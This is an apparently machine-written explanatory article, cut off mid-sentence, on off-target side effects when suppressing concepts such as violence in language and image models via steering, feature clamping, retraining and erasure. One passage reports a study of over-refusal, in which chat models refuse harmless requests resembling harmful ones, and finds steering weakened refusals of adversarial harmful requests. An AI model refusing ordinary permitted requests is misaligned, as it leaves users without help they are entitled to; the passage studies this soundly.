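# Off-target side effects of suppressing a concept in a generative model

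## How a concept is suppressed in a generative model

A generative model learns from a large collection of text or images how to produce more of the same kind. Developers want to keep some of what it learns out of its output, such as violence, slurs, nudity, or a living painter's style. Here, a concept is any property that an output can have or lack, and suppression is any intervention meant to make a concept appear less often or less strongly. Suppression can also cause unintended changes.

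Suppose a publisher uses a language model to draft adventure stories for young readers, and its engineers steer the model away from violence. The knife fights disappear, but the stories also become cheerful, which nobody asked for. A smuggler apologises, a storm blows over by the second paragraph, and a story about a funeral ends with a picnic. How this side effect could arise depends on which of several methods the engineers used to suppress violence.

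### From prompt to text or picture

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The guard raised his", for example, it might give "hand" a probability of 0.3 and "sword" 0.2. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Because every token becomes part of the input for the next, a small early change in the probabilities can lead to a quite different story.

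The model runs its calculation through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation. The list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to the activation and passes the sum on. Anything an engineer adds at a middle layer therefore carries through to the final layer, which converts the activation into token probabilities.

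An image diffusion model begins with random noise. At each of many steps, a neural network estimates which part of the current image is noise, and the program uses that estimate to produce a slightly cleaner image, until a picture remains. The prompt enters through a text encoder, which turns words into vectors, and through cross-attention, which lets each region of the image draw on the words relevant to it. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, sort suppression methods by whether they intervene at the encoder, at cross-attention, or deeper in the denoising network. To make the picture follow the prompt closely, the program usually estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and amplifies the difference between the two estimates. One of the best-known erasure methods, described below, reverses the sign of this difference.

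### Subtracting or removing a direction

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). It relies on the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so that moving an activation along that direction strengthens the concept and moving it the opposite way weakens it.

The most common way to find a concept's direction is to compare average activations. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) describe a typical method in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They instruct a model to write text that shows the concept and collect 500 responses. They collect 500 more for comparison, either with the opposite instruction or with no prompt. They run both sets through the model they want to steer, record the activations at one layer, and average each set. The direction v is the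 first average minus the second. It reflects every average difference between the two sets' activations, which may include differences other than the concept.

With the direction in hand, an engineer can subtract a fixed amount of it from every activation:

h′ = h − a v

Here h is the original activation, h′ the new one, and a the steering strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same operation for personality traits, written as addition with a negative coefficient. The alternative is to remove the component along the direction altogether, whatever its size:

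h′ = h − (h·v) v

This second formula assumes that v has length 1. The dot product h·v, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, measures how far the activation h extends along v.

A two-dimensional example shows how the operations differ. Suppose the violent examples average (5, 6) and the peaceful ones average (2, 2). Subtracting the peaceful average from the violent one gives (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The violent average has a component of 7.8 along v, and the peaceful average has a component of 2.8. We can then apply each operation, with a = 5, to one activation from a violent sentence and one from a peaceful sentence.

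| | Original h | After subtracting 5v | After removing the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent sentence | (6, 5), reach 7.6 | (3, 1), reach 2.6 | (1.44, −1.08), reach 0 |
| Peaceful sentence | (3, 1), reach 2.6 | (0, −3), reach −2.4 | (1.44, −1.08), reach 0 |

Subtraction moves the violent sentence to where the peaceful one began, as the engineers intended. It also moves the peaceful sentence by the same distance, to a reach well below the peaceful average. Removal moves each activation only as far as its own reach, so it disturbs the peaceful sentence less. But it sets both reaches to zero, which is below the 2.8 typical of ordinary peaceful text, and there is no reason to treat zero as the natural level of violence in a story. Because both sentences now have the same reach, later layers can no longer use v to tell them apart, although real activations would still differ in thousands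 of other dimensions.

Steering methods also differ in how they find the direction and in where and when they apply it. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, divide a steering method into generating candidate directions, selecting the best one, and applying it. One method they compare adds a vector at a single layer, and only to tokens after the instruction, while another removes the component along the direction at every layer and token. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, learn the direction by training instead of averaging, and their removal formula changes the activation only when its component along that direction is positive. Other variants intervene only when an input triggers them.

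### Turning down a learned feature

A sparse autoencoder finds candidate directions without anyone first naming a concept and gathering examples, as a difference of averages requires. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of many candidate directions, under a penalty that keeps most of the coefficients at zero for any token. Researchers call each direction a feature and label it afterwards by looking at the text on which it is active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

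An engineer suppresses a concept this way by clamping its feature, which means holding it at a low value while the model runs. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on mistakes in computer code. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to a large negative value and gave the model a faulty program, the model wrote out the result that the program would have produced without the fault. The label "code errors" would not have been enough to predict the effect in this case, since turning the feature down could also have meant fewer mistakes.

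In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to toxicity in two small open models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They fed a string of profane and derogatory terms through ready-made autoencoders, noted which features activated, and discarded the irrelevant ones by hand. Then they either set a toxic feature to zero or subtracted its direction from the activations. The subtraction works as before, with v taken from the autoencoder. Zeroing is gentler because it leaves the feature unchanged on tokens where it is inactive.

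### Retraining the weights

Steering must be applied every time the model runs, and anyone with a copy of the model can turn it off. Retraining builds the suppression into the weights. For language models, the simplest way to do this is further training on text that doesn't contain the concept. Safety tuning of chat models commonly uses preferences instead. People or another model choose the better of two answers, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely and answers like the rejected one less likely.

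Engineers can also do arithmetic on the weights themselves. They train a copy of the model on toxic text, take the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, and subtract a multiple of it from the original:

θ′ = θ − λ(θ_toxic − θ)

In this formula, θ stands for all the weights and λ has the same role as a above. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) get a similar effect indirectly. They generate text to which the original model assigns a much higher probability than its toxic copy does, then fine-tune on that text. Because it is ordinary text, it can also be used to fine-tune other models. They generated it with GPT-2 and used it on OPT, Falcon and LLaMA-2.

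In image models, researchers call this kind of suppression concept erasure. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced a method that needs only the name of the concept and no new pictures. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and give it a half-finished image. The copy estimates the noise once with the concept's name as the prompt, written ε(x, c), and once with no prompt, ε(x). They then train the new model, whenever it receives that name, to output

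ε(x) − η [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

The bracketed term is the push that the name would normally give the picture. The minus sign reverses that push, and η sets its size. After 1,000 small updates, a prompt containing "Van Gogh" should steer the picture away from Van Gogh's style.

The side effects depend partly on which weights the training is allowed to change. To erase a named artist, Gandikota and colleagues retrain the cross-attention weights, because these respond to the words of the prompt. To erase nudity, they deliberately make a broader change by retraining the other weights, because a picture can contain nudity even if the prompt never mentions it. Other methods map the target concept onto a generic stand-in, or calculate new cross-attention weights from a formula without training. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) surveys both families.

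### Instructing the model

The method that takes the least work is to instruct the model to avoid the concept. A developer places an instruction such as "do not describe violence" ahead of the user's prompt, and this text influences the activations the model computes. The developer doesn't have to change the weights or find a direction in the activations that represents the concept. For image models, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a related approach in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Users of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, also write negative prompts, which name what to keep out of the picture.

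A developer can reword or lengthen an instruction but can't set its strength with a coefficient, and the same words may have a strong effect on one prompt and a weak effect on another.

### Steering strength

In methods that have a coefficient, a value that is too small leaves the knife fights in the text, and one that is too large makes the text incoherent. The two-dimensional example shows why a large value does this. Transformers rescale activations before later layers use them, so an activation's direction matters more than its length. Rescaled to length 1, the violent and peaceful sentences start out at (0.77, 0.64) and (0.95, 0.32), which are easy to tell apart. After subtracting 100v from each and rescaling again, they become (−0.58, −0.81) and (−0.59, −0.81). They are now almost identical because the subtracted vector dominates everything else in the activation, including the information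 about what the user wrote.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, for transformers in general, the token probabilities stop depending on the prompt as the steering strength grows without bound. As the strength increases, probability concentrates on a few tokens. In some of their runs the most likely token was a hyphen or a full stop, and the output degenerated. For weak steering, they analysed a simplified, perfectly trained model and found that the loss in predictive accuracy grows with the square of the strength. Halving the strength therefore reduces the loss to about a quarter, but any nonzero strength causes some loss.

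The usable steering strengths lie between those too weak to have an effect and those that make the text incoherent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 for adding traits to a model's answers. The traits were strongest at low to moderate coefficients, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest staying below the strength at which the text visibly degenerates and choosing the one that best achieves the aim within a fixed limit on lost quality. Removing a component has no such coefficient because it sets the component to zero, but an engineer can still choose how many layers to apply it to.

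### What developers usually check

A quality budget covers only the qualities that someone measures. Developers normally check whether the concept is gone and whether the model still works. Goyal and colleagues, for example, had the models continue 1,199 prompts likely to draw out toxic text, by up to 20 tokens each, and ran a toxicity classifier on the results. A judge model (a language model that scores another's output) rated fluency from 0 to 2. They measured general ability by averaging scores on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language understanding. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing steering methods, uses a judge model to score whether the concept is present, whether the response relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent.

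None of these scores measures mood. A multiple-choice test records only which answers the model picked, and a model that writes cheerfully can pick the same answers as one that writes gloomily. Twenty tokens are too few to show how a story ends. Lu and colleagues also count distinct words and word sequences across 25 continuations of each prompt, which would detect repetitive wording but miss 25 happy endings that are worded differently. The scores can miss even a loss of coherence. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which steered the small open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, reports that declines in knowledge and fluency scores did not predict this loss.

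Researchers run a similar set of checks on image models. They use a classifier to test whether the erased concept is gone and whether a sample of other concepts remains. They also use the Fréchet Inception Distance to compare the overall statistics of a batch of generated pictures with those of a reference batch, and they score how well each picture matches its prompt. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that the existing measures capture side effects incompletely. If a prompt for "a doctor" began to return only young men, every picture would still match its prompt. The batch statistics might change, but the distance alone would not show that age or sex was the cause.

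The publisher's story model would pass the equivalent checks for text. The classifier detects no violence, the test scores don't drop, and the judge model correctly gives the funeral picnic passage a 2 for fluency.

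## What counts as an off-target effect

The picnic at the end of the funeral story looks like a clear side effect, but the publisher's stories would have become somewhat more cheerful no matter how well the engineers did their work. Violent stories tend to be grim, so removing them from a collection brightens its average mood even if the remaining stories are unchanged.

An off-target effect, or side effect, is a change in anything other than the target, the concept or behaviour that developers set out to change. Measuring one requires a baseline. If the target is violence, the original model is a poor baseline because it still produces violence, so part of any difference from it is the intended loss of violence. A better baseline is a model that never produces violence and otherwise differs from the original as little as possible.

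### The closest model without the concept

To find that model we need a measure of how much two models differ. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives output x to some prompt, and r(x) the probability that a changed model does. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(r‖p) = Σ r(x) log [r(x) / p(x)]

We take each output that the changed model can produce, divide its new probability by its old one, and take the logarithm. We then average these logarithms, weighting each by the output's new probability. The result is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the changed model favours outputs that were rare before. The order of r and p matters. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) points out that the reverse divergence is infinite whenever the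 changed model rules out something the old one could produce, and ruling things out is the purpose of suppression.

Many models never produce violence, including one that prints the same harmless sentence every time. Among all of them, exactly one has the smallest divergence from p. It is p conditioned on "not C", where C is the concept. To get it, we set the probability of every output containing C to zero and scale up the others by a common factor:

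q(x) = p(x) / (1 − p(C)) for every output x without C

Here p(C) is the share of the original outputs that contain the concept. If 20% of the stories are violent, removing them makes each of the others 1.25 times as likely. A peaceful story that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely.

A short calculation shows why q is the closest. For any model r that never produces C, we can replace p(x) in the divergence with q(x) multiplied by 1 − p(C), which gives

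KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) − log(1 − p(C))

The last term is the same for every such model, and KL(r‖q) is never negative and is zero only when r equals q. So q has the smallest divergence, −log(1 − p(C)), which is about 0.22 when 20% of the outputs are violent. The equation also divides the total change made by any complete suppression into a part that no method can avoid and a remainder that a better method could reduce.

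Researchers working on different problems have arrived at the same distribution. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use it to filter wrong answers from the output of a model that writes mathematical proofs. *EGLOCE* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for images but replaces the strict ban with a gradual penalty because the ban is intractable.

Sampling from q is simple in principle. We run the original model and discard any output that contains C, repeating until one passes. If 20% of stories are violent, this takes 1.25 attempts on average. Building a model that produces q directly is much harder. Blocking forbidden words as they come up, for instance, gives a different distribution. Suppose half of the stories open in a tavern and never turn violent, while the other half open on a battlefield and turn violent 40% of the time. Under q, 62.5%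 of the stories open in the tavern, because more of those survive the filter. A word-by-word block leaves the openings at half and half, because they contain nothing to block, and forces the battlefield stories that would have turned violent to continue differently. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) proved in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that for some models and constraints no efficient token-by-token model can match q, assuming that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find). Developers can still use q as a baseline, because that only requires samples.

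### Unavoidable and excess shift

Suppose we score the sentiment of each story, meaning how positive or negative its wording is, from −1 to +1. The violent 20% average −0.6 and the rest average +0.1. The original model's overall mean is then

0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.04

Under q only the non-violent stories remain, so the mean is +0.1. This is 0.14 higher than the original model's mean, and that difference is the unavoidable shift, which results from simply removing the outputs that contain the concept. If the steered model's stories average +0.4, the excess shift is the additional 0.30 above the baseline. Comparing the steered model directly with the original would overstate the steering's side effect as 0.44, because nearly a third of that shift is unavoidable.

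The unavoidable shift in any average equals p(C) times the difference between the average for outputs without the concept and the average for outputs with it, here 0.2 × 0.7. On a scale two points wide, the shift can't exceed 2p(C). If a model produced violence in 1% of its stories, ideal removal could raise mean sentiment by at most 0.02. If the measured rise were 0.1, at least 0.08 of it would be excess, and we could tell this without scoring the violent stories separately.

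A before-and-after comparison can also miss an excess shift. If the steered stories still averaged −0.04, sentiment would appear unaffected. But removing the violent stories, which had been pulling the mean down, should have raised it to +0.1, so the remaining stories must have become gloomier. Even a mean of +0.1 would not rule out an off-target effect. If half the stories scored +1 and the other half −0.8, the mean would still be +0.1, but readers would notice the difference.

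Kim and colleagues measured an excess shift directly, although they were adding a concept rather than suppressing one. They gave GPT-2, a small model, the bleak first two sentences of a short story and required a highly positive last sentence. Only about one continuation in 200 met this condition, and these were samples from the ideal distribution. The researchers then added a prompt encouraging a happy ending and again kept only the continuations that met the condition. Both sets had happy endings, so any other difference between them was excess. The prompted stories turned cheerful sooner and were more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.956, against 0.876 in the ideal set. When the researchers instead trained the model towards the ideal distribution, the figure was 0.868. Similarly, when they required the word "amazing" in texts from Gemma-2B, the prompted texts tended to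 use it near the beginning, while in the ideal set it could appear almost anywhere.

Zhang and colleagues suppressed toxicity in a T5 model with 220 million parameters that wrote replies to online comments. A classifier found toxic wording in 8.2% of its original replies. The model always picked the most likely token, so each comment had one fixed reply, and an update that only blocked toxic words would have left about 92% of the replies unchanged. Two existing training methods reduced toxicity by more than three quarters but left only 2% and 20% of the replies unchanged. The best of the researchers' own methods left 40% unchanged. Most of the replies that changed had therefore not been flagged as toxic. Some of the changes may have been trivial, since one altered word makes a reply count as changed. But one of the existing methods also added stray question marks, which appeared 1,122 times,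 compared with 4 before.

An unavoidable shift can still be unwelcome. Zhang and colleagues note that filtering out bad text also removes the language that occurs alongside it. If stories about sailors turn violent more often than stories about bakers, the ideal model writes about sailors less often. Likewise, an ideal image model shows a group of people less often if that group appears disproportionately with the suppressed concept. A developer may well want to correct such a shift, but that is a separate goal that requires deliberately moving away from q.

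### Prompts that never call for the concept, and prompts that demand it

Because users choose the prompts, we have to work out the baseline separately for each prompt. In the example above, the model chose between the tavern and the battlefield. If instead half the users ask for a tavern and half for a battlefield, then half of the stories should still take place on the battlefield after violence is suppressed. Pooling all the outputs and discarding the violent ones would leave too many tavern stories in the baseline and make it too cheerful.

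Some prompts never lead to the concept. If someone asks the publisher's model for a lemon cake recipe, p(C) is zero, q is the same as p, and the unavoidable shift is zero, so any change in the recipe is excess. Such prompts make a clean test because nobody has to estimate q or decide which outputs are violent. They are also a demanding test for steering that subtracts the same vector for every prompt.

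Prompts such as "Describe the duel in which the captain dies" are at the other extreme. If 99% of the original outputs are violent, the unavoidable change is 4.6, and at 99.9% it is 6.9. If all of them are violent, the formula for q divides by zero and there is no baseline. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives the same quantity for models forced to write in a fixed format and calls it a projection tax. The tax is larger the less likely the model was to produce the permitted outputs without the constraint.

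The baseline can be well defined and still be useless if almost every output contains C. Suppose C is violence and the prompt asks for a duel. Perhaps one output in a thousand contains no violence, because the text breaks off before the first blow or because the model writes about a chess match instead. Conditioning on "not C" makes these accidents a thousand times as likely and makes them the standard for an ideal response, though no reader would consider them ideal.

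For such prompts, somebody has to decide what should appear instead. The publisher's model could decline, describe the captain's funeral, or have the duellists make peace. Designers of image erasure methods often explicitly choose a stand-in for the erased concept, which *SELECT* (2025) calls an "anchor". If nobody chooses well, the result can be arbitrary. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) reports that a model that has lost "dog" often produces a coherent picture of something unrelated when asked for one.

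The choice of replacement also affects other concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared several replacements for each erased concept. Models retained other concepts best when the replacement was closely related to the erased concept, such as "dog" for "English springer", and less well when it was unrelated or empty.

When a prompt demands the concept, a developer has to write down the intended replacement and count departures from it as off-target. Some of the prompt's requirements usually don't depend on the concept, and the model should still meet them. If the user wanted the duel in rhyming verse and set in Lisbon, the suppressed model should still write in rhyming verse about Lisbon, even if what happens to the captain changes.

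### Lost abilities and changed behaviour

Side effects differ in kind as well as in size. A model may lose knowledge or skill, so that it can no longer do something it could do before. Or it may keep its abilities and act differently, which is behavioural drift. Either can happen close to the target or far from it. For the publisher's model, the possibilities include these:

| | Close to violence | Far from violence |
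|---|---|---|
| Loss of ability | Gets first aid for a stab wound wrong | Makes mistakes in arithmetic |
| Behavioural drift | Avoids quarrels and danger | Praises the user more often |

The size of the unavoidable shift depends only on how differently outputs with and without the concept score, not on how close the measured property is to the concept in meaning. Quarrels are more common in violent stories, so removing violence will unavoidably reduce them. If violent stories also happened to be shorter, ideal removal would raise average length, even though length has nothing to do with violence.

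Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes only its target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide it into three parts. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its scores on unrelated tests. Control specificity means it keeps a closely related behaviour that the developer wants to protect. Robust specificity means it also keeps that behaviour under unfamiliar conditions, including deliberate attacks. In twelve earlier works on steering, they found one full check and one partial check of control specificity, and no check of robust specificity.

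They tested the scheme by reducing over-refusal, the tendency of chat models to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. This task differs from suppressing a harmful concept. The protected behaviour was refusal of harmful requests. They steered four small open models with five methods, choosing the steering strength to balance answering more harmless requests against still refusing harmful ones. The table gives their results for the difference-of-averages method, with the original score first and the change after steering in brackets. Higher is better in every column.

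| Model | Answers harmless look-alikes | General knowledge | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 (+0.08) | 0.55 (−0.07) | 0.97 (−0.04) | 0.55 (−0.28) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.84 (+0.10) | 0.62 (−0.03) | 0.88 (−0.02) | 0.60 (−0.16) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 (+0.32) | 0.49 (+0.01) | 0.95 (−0.08) | 0.92 (−0.15) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 (+0.18) | 0.29 (0.00) | 0.92 (+0.04) | 0.60 (−0.16) |

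The main side effect of the steering was reduced safety on harmful requests in adversarial wording. These scores, in the last column, fell by between 0.05 and 0.30 in all twenty combinations of model and method, even though the examples used to build the steering vectors included harmful requests paired with refusals. In the Qwen model, the activations for these adversarial requests lay close to those for harmless ones, so steering the model towards answering harmless requests affected both. Judging by the first three columns, the steering worked and did little other damage. Loss of ability was rarer than loss of safety, and the clearest case was one trained vector that cut the Qwen model's general-knowledge score from 0.62 to 0.33.

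In a second experiment with the same design, Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models still answered correctly when given no document, but they became more likely to use documents irrelevant to the question.

In the over-refusal experiment, steering pushed the models towards answering more, which is also the direction of weaker defences. Suppressing violence pushes them towards answering less, so the neighbouring behaviour to protect would be willingness to answer harmless questions about knives, battles and crime novels. The scheme carries over to that case, but the sizes in the table may not. The scheme can also miss a change in mood, because mood is a control property only if a developer thinks to name it.

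Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early study of a model long since superseded, found unexpected off-target effects. Its researchers varied 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, each from strong suppression to strong amplification. Scores on two knowledge tests held up reasonably well at steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Within it, amplifying a feature that was active on discussions of gender bias raised a gender-bias score by 10% and an age-bias score by 13%. Amplifying a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while amplifying a feature for immigrants taking jobs increased it by only 3.9%. Side effects can also be beneficial, as when steering a feature for presenting multiple perspectives reduced bias scores in all nine categories tested.

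The immigration result may be partly unavoidable. If people who oppose abortion in the training text also tend to oppose immigration, a model that adopts the first view should, on average, move towards the second. Anthropic suspected correlations of this kind, and a test with ordinary instructions partly supports this. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) told the model to adopt various positions on abortion and then asked it about immigration. It chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time when told to be generally against abortion, and 16% when told to be generally in favour of abortion rights. The test used no feature steering, so the connection can't be only a fault of the autoencoder. But the figure rose to 41% when they told the model to support abortion rights strongly, whereas a simple correlation between the opinions would imply a fall.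 The researchers did not compute a conditional baseline, so we can't tell from their figures how much of either shift was excess.

### Where the concept ends

All these calculations assume we can tell which outputs contain C. Whether a story contains violence is often debatable, and work on erasing concepts from image models shows that the answer matters a great deal.

Saha and colleagues built a benchmark called SEE that arranges 79 kinds of object in a tree, with "vehicle" above "car" and "car" above "red car" and "small red metallic car". Erasing a concept should remove it and everything below it, and leave everything else intact. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and used image classifiers to check whether the requested objects appeared. For prompts that should have been unaffected, the share of pictures with the right object fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%,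 with larger drops for concepts closer to the target.

Erasing "red car", for example, damaged pictures of a red bus, which is a side effect by any reasonable reading of the request. A few of the original bus pictures may have had a red car parked behind the bus. Ideal removal would discard only those, so almost all of the damage to the bus is excess.

Side effects are harder to identify when the prompt includes the erased concept. After a method had erased "couch", the prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant produced a blue plant. In tests of this kind, the unedited model gave the second object the first one's attribute about 35% of the time, and the edited models did so 52% to 62% of the time. Blue plants are an unwanted result of removing couches, but the unedited model's pictures are a weak baseline here because most of them contain a couch. Saha and colleagues compared the edited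 models with all of these pictures. The fair comparison would be with the few in which the unedited model left out the couch by accident. If the blue often moved to the plant in those pictures as well, some of the increase would be unavoidable.

They also found that models with "vehicle" erased still drew bicycles. By their rule, this is incomplete suppression rather than a side effect, because a bicycle is a vehicle. A developer who wanted to erase only motor vehicles would count the same result as a success.

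Another benchmark, EraseBench, focuses on concepts similar to the erased one. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erased concepts such as "koala" from Stable Diffusion and then prompted it for look-alikes such as a tree kangaroo. Several of the erased models could no longer draw a tree kangaroo properly, which is a side effect because only "koala" was meant to be erased. Across ten sets of look-alikes, a classifier recognised the requested look-alike in 85% of the original model's pictures and in 64% to 83% after erasure, depending on the method. The method that scored 83% left the erased concept recognisable in 42% of the pictures prompted for it, while the most thorough method scored 65% and left the erased concept recognisable in 8%. Even recognisable look-alikes often had distorted bodies or other flaws, and most of the eleven people who compared pairs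 of pictures preferred the original model's.

An effect is excess whenever it goes beyond the baseline, even if no existing method can avoid it. Removing koalas thoroughly may require some harm to tree kangaroos, and Amara and colleagues found some evidence of such a trade-off. When they added tigers and panthers to the concepts that a method should preserve while erasing "cat", the tigers improved, but cats began to reappear. Some of the harm may also come from the choice of replacement. In the methods that need an anchor, Amara and colleagues mapped erased concepts to an empty prompt, whereas *Fantastic Targets* found that using close relatives as replacements preserves more. However, when Amara and colleagues tried a few related anchors, such as "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh, they saw no consistent improvement in the quality of neighbouring concepts.

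Off-target effects are hardest to define when the erased concept is a painter. The classifier recognised artists with styles similar to the erased one in 69% of the original pictures, and in only 23% to 61% after erasure. Erasing Degas visibly changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt, who worked in the same circle. These changes are all off-target if C is "pictures that someone requested by the name of Degas". If C is "pictures that look like a Degas", some of the original pictures for the Cassatt prompt contained C, and changing them was correct. A developer who is worried about copying a style probably has the look in mind, while one who has promised an artist that the model will ignore their name needs the definition based on the name. The same edited model would have more side effects under the definition based on the name.

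In text, the classifier that detects violence sets this boundary, and if it flags too much, suppression seems more precise than it is. Suppose the publisher's classifier flags the violent 20% of stories and another 10% that are gloomy but not violent, with a mean sentiment of −0.5. The remaining stories now average about +0.19 instead of +0.10. The steered model's stories are the same as before, but their excess shift from this baseline drops from 0.30 to 0.21.

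## Why suppressing one concept changes others

The publisher's steered stories were 0.30 more positive than the loss of the violent ones could explain. Subtracting a direction from a model's activations can cause such an excess in at least three ways. The violent examples used to compute the direction may have been gloomier than the peaceful ones, so that the direction includes mood. The model may represent violence and mood along overlapping directions, so subtracting even a perfect violence direction would change both. Or later layers may turn a change in violence into a change in mood.

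### Contaminated examples

The difference-of-averages method keeps every systematic difference between the two sets of examples. Suppose one axis of the activation space measures violence and another, perpendicular to it, measures positivity. If the violent examples average 3 units more violence and 1 unit less positivity than the peaceful ones, the difference is (3, −1). Dividing this by its length, √10 (about 3.16), gives v = (0.949, −0.316). Subtracting 4v from an activation lowers violence by about 3.8 and raises positivity by about 1.26.

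The engineers wanted only the first of these changes. Because they subtract the same vector from every activation, positivity also rises by 1.26 in the lemon cake recipe, where the unavoidable shift is zero. Collecting more examples would not help, because averaging removes random differences but not systematic ones. Pairing each violent scene with a peaceful version that has the same characters and setting cancels what the two versions share, but it doesn't cancel the gloom if the violent versions are consistently gloomier.

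Removing the component along v has a different flaw. For example, a cheerful, peaceful activation at (0, 3) has a component of −0.949 along v, and removing it moves the activation to (0.9, 2.7). The text becomes slightly less cheerful and slightly more violent, because cheerfulness counts as negative violence along the contaminated direction.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated a set of examples. They took ten concepts from the AxBench benchmark and built two example sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. They computed each concept's steering vector as its average activation minus the average over all the concepts. With the skewed examples, the cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction reached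 0.849, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. The steering score, which runs from 0 to 2, fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic direction from the vector restored the score to 0.583, so the contamination caused the loss.

This experiment added concepts instead of suppressing them, and a skew of 90% is extreme. The score also shows only that contamination made steering worse, not how far the topic spread into the text.

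Contamination can also be unintentional. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to improve how a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Researchers build such a vector by comparing the model's correct and incorrect answers on contradictory pairs. The correct answers are all "contradiction", and the incorrect ones are nearly all "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. The vector therefore captures a preference for answering "contradiction" over "entailment". With one version of the vector, accuracy on genuine entailment pairs fell to 44.2%.

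### Overlapping representations

Now suppose the examples are perfectly balanced and v is a pure violence direction. Later layers still have to get the mood of the text from the same activation. In the simplest case they do so with a dot product, r·h, where r is a direction whose reading tells them how positive the text is. After subtraction, the reading becomes

r·h′ = r·h − a (r·v)

Subtracting 4v, where v is the violence direction, leaves the positivity reading unchanged only if the positivity direction r is at right angles to v. If r and v have length 1 and the cosine between them is −0.2, they are about 102 degrees apart, and the subtraction raises the positivity reading by 0.8. If the engineers instead remove the activation h's component along v, the reading changes by −(h·v)(r·v), so the side effect grows with the amount of violence in the activation.

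*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines side effects inside a model using directions other than the target. The collateral change along one of these directions is the change in the activation's dot product with it, and collateral damage is the average of the squared changes over all of them. Where many meaningful directions cluster together, moving an activation towards or away from the cluster changes its dot product with all of them at once.

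A model doesn't have enough dimensions to avoid the problem by keeping all its directions perpendicular. A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, while a language model may need to represent millions of properties. The model can fit them in by allowing small overlaps, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and they call the effect of one property on the reading of another interference.

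A model can filter out interference between features, but steering can cause interference that the filter doesn't remove. For example, suppose three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the cosine between any two is −0.5. When only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A threshold that sets negative readings to zero gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first feature is then suppressed in a text that doesn't contain it, by subtracting its direction from an activation of zero, the readings become −1, 0.5 and 0.5. The threshold sets the −1 to zero but passes the other two, so later layers respond as if both of the other features were half present.

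In a large model, accidental overlaps are much smaller than in this example. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016, so a steering strength of 4 would move an unrelated reading by about 0.06. Larger overlaps usually have a cause. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, between features that share space because they rarely occur together, from structural interference, which reflects real relationships in the data.

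Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how structural interference can develop. They trained a small network to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia, and then to reconstruct the lists. In such a network, the reconstructed value of word i is

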